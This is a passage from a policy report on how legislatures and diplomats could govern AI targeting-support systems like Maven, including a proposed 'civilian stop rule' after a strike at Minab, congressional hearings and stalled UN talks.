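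Soldiers might complain that the scheme lets policy and legislation add to the restraints in the laws of war but never loosen them. The danger to soldiers is a good reason to require elected officials to approve the strictest policies, but not a reason to weaken the legal minimum.

Legislation also depends on a government that obeys it, which the Pentagon's treatment of its civilian-harm programme puts in doubt.

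### What legislatures and diplomats are doing

Congress has begun to look at advisory software as well as weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to systems that materially influence planning, target development, the choice of weapons or recommendations to attack. That would close much of the gap left by Directive 3000.09.

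Brian Hudson, who describes the bill in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), wants Congress to go further. Under his rule, credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the system in comparable missions, start an independent review of the data and the approvals, and require the Pentagon to explain publicly what part the system played. He borrows the idea from software companies, which stop releasing new features when a service fails too often. Such a rule would have paused Maven for strikes similar to the one at Minab on the first day of the war. Maven went on to support almost all of the war's roughly 13,500 strikes.

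That would have been a serious loss for commanders, and it might not always help civilians, since staff working without the software could make more mistakes under the same pressure. An enemy could also invent atrocities to trigger a pause. A narrower version seems more workable, in which the army would suspend only recommendations that rest on the kind of data that failed, which after Minab meant old records of fixed buildings. Either version would at least require someone to judge the system during the war.

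Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on September 16 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn drew up questions for members to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm (*Questions for Congress*, 2026). Without the answers, legislators can't know which standard the current systems follow, which makes it hard to tighten the limits on them.

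International talks are further behind. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but the forum works by consensus, so a few governments can block a treaty, as the United States and Russia did in November 2026. The General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, but they are not binding. More than fifty states have endorsed a US-led 2023 declaration on responsible military AI, which calls for legal reviews but is not binding either.

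Most of this diplomacy concerns weapons that attack without human intervention. A targeting-support system can fall outside it because an officer formally decides, even if he has only 20 seconds. The General Assembly took up military AI more broadly in December 2024 and asked for states' views. The ICRC's submission, which Hudson cites, recommends reviewing attacks afterward and retesting or suspending any system whose reliability or legality comes into doubt. A government could adopt both measures without waiting for a treaty.
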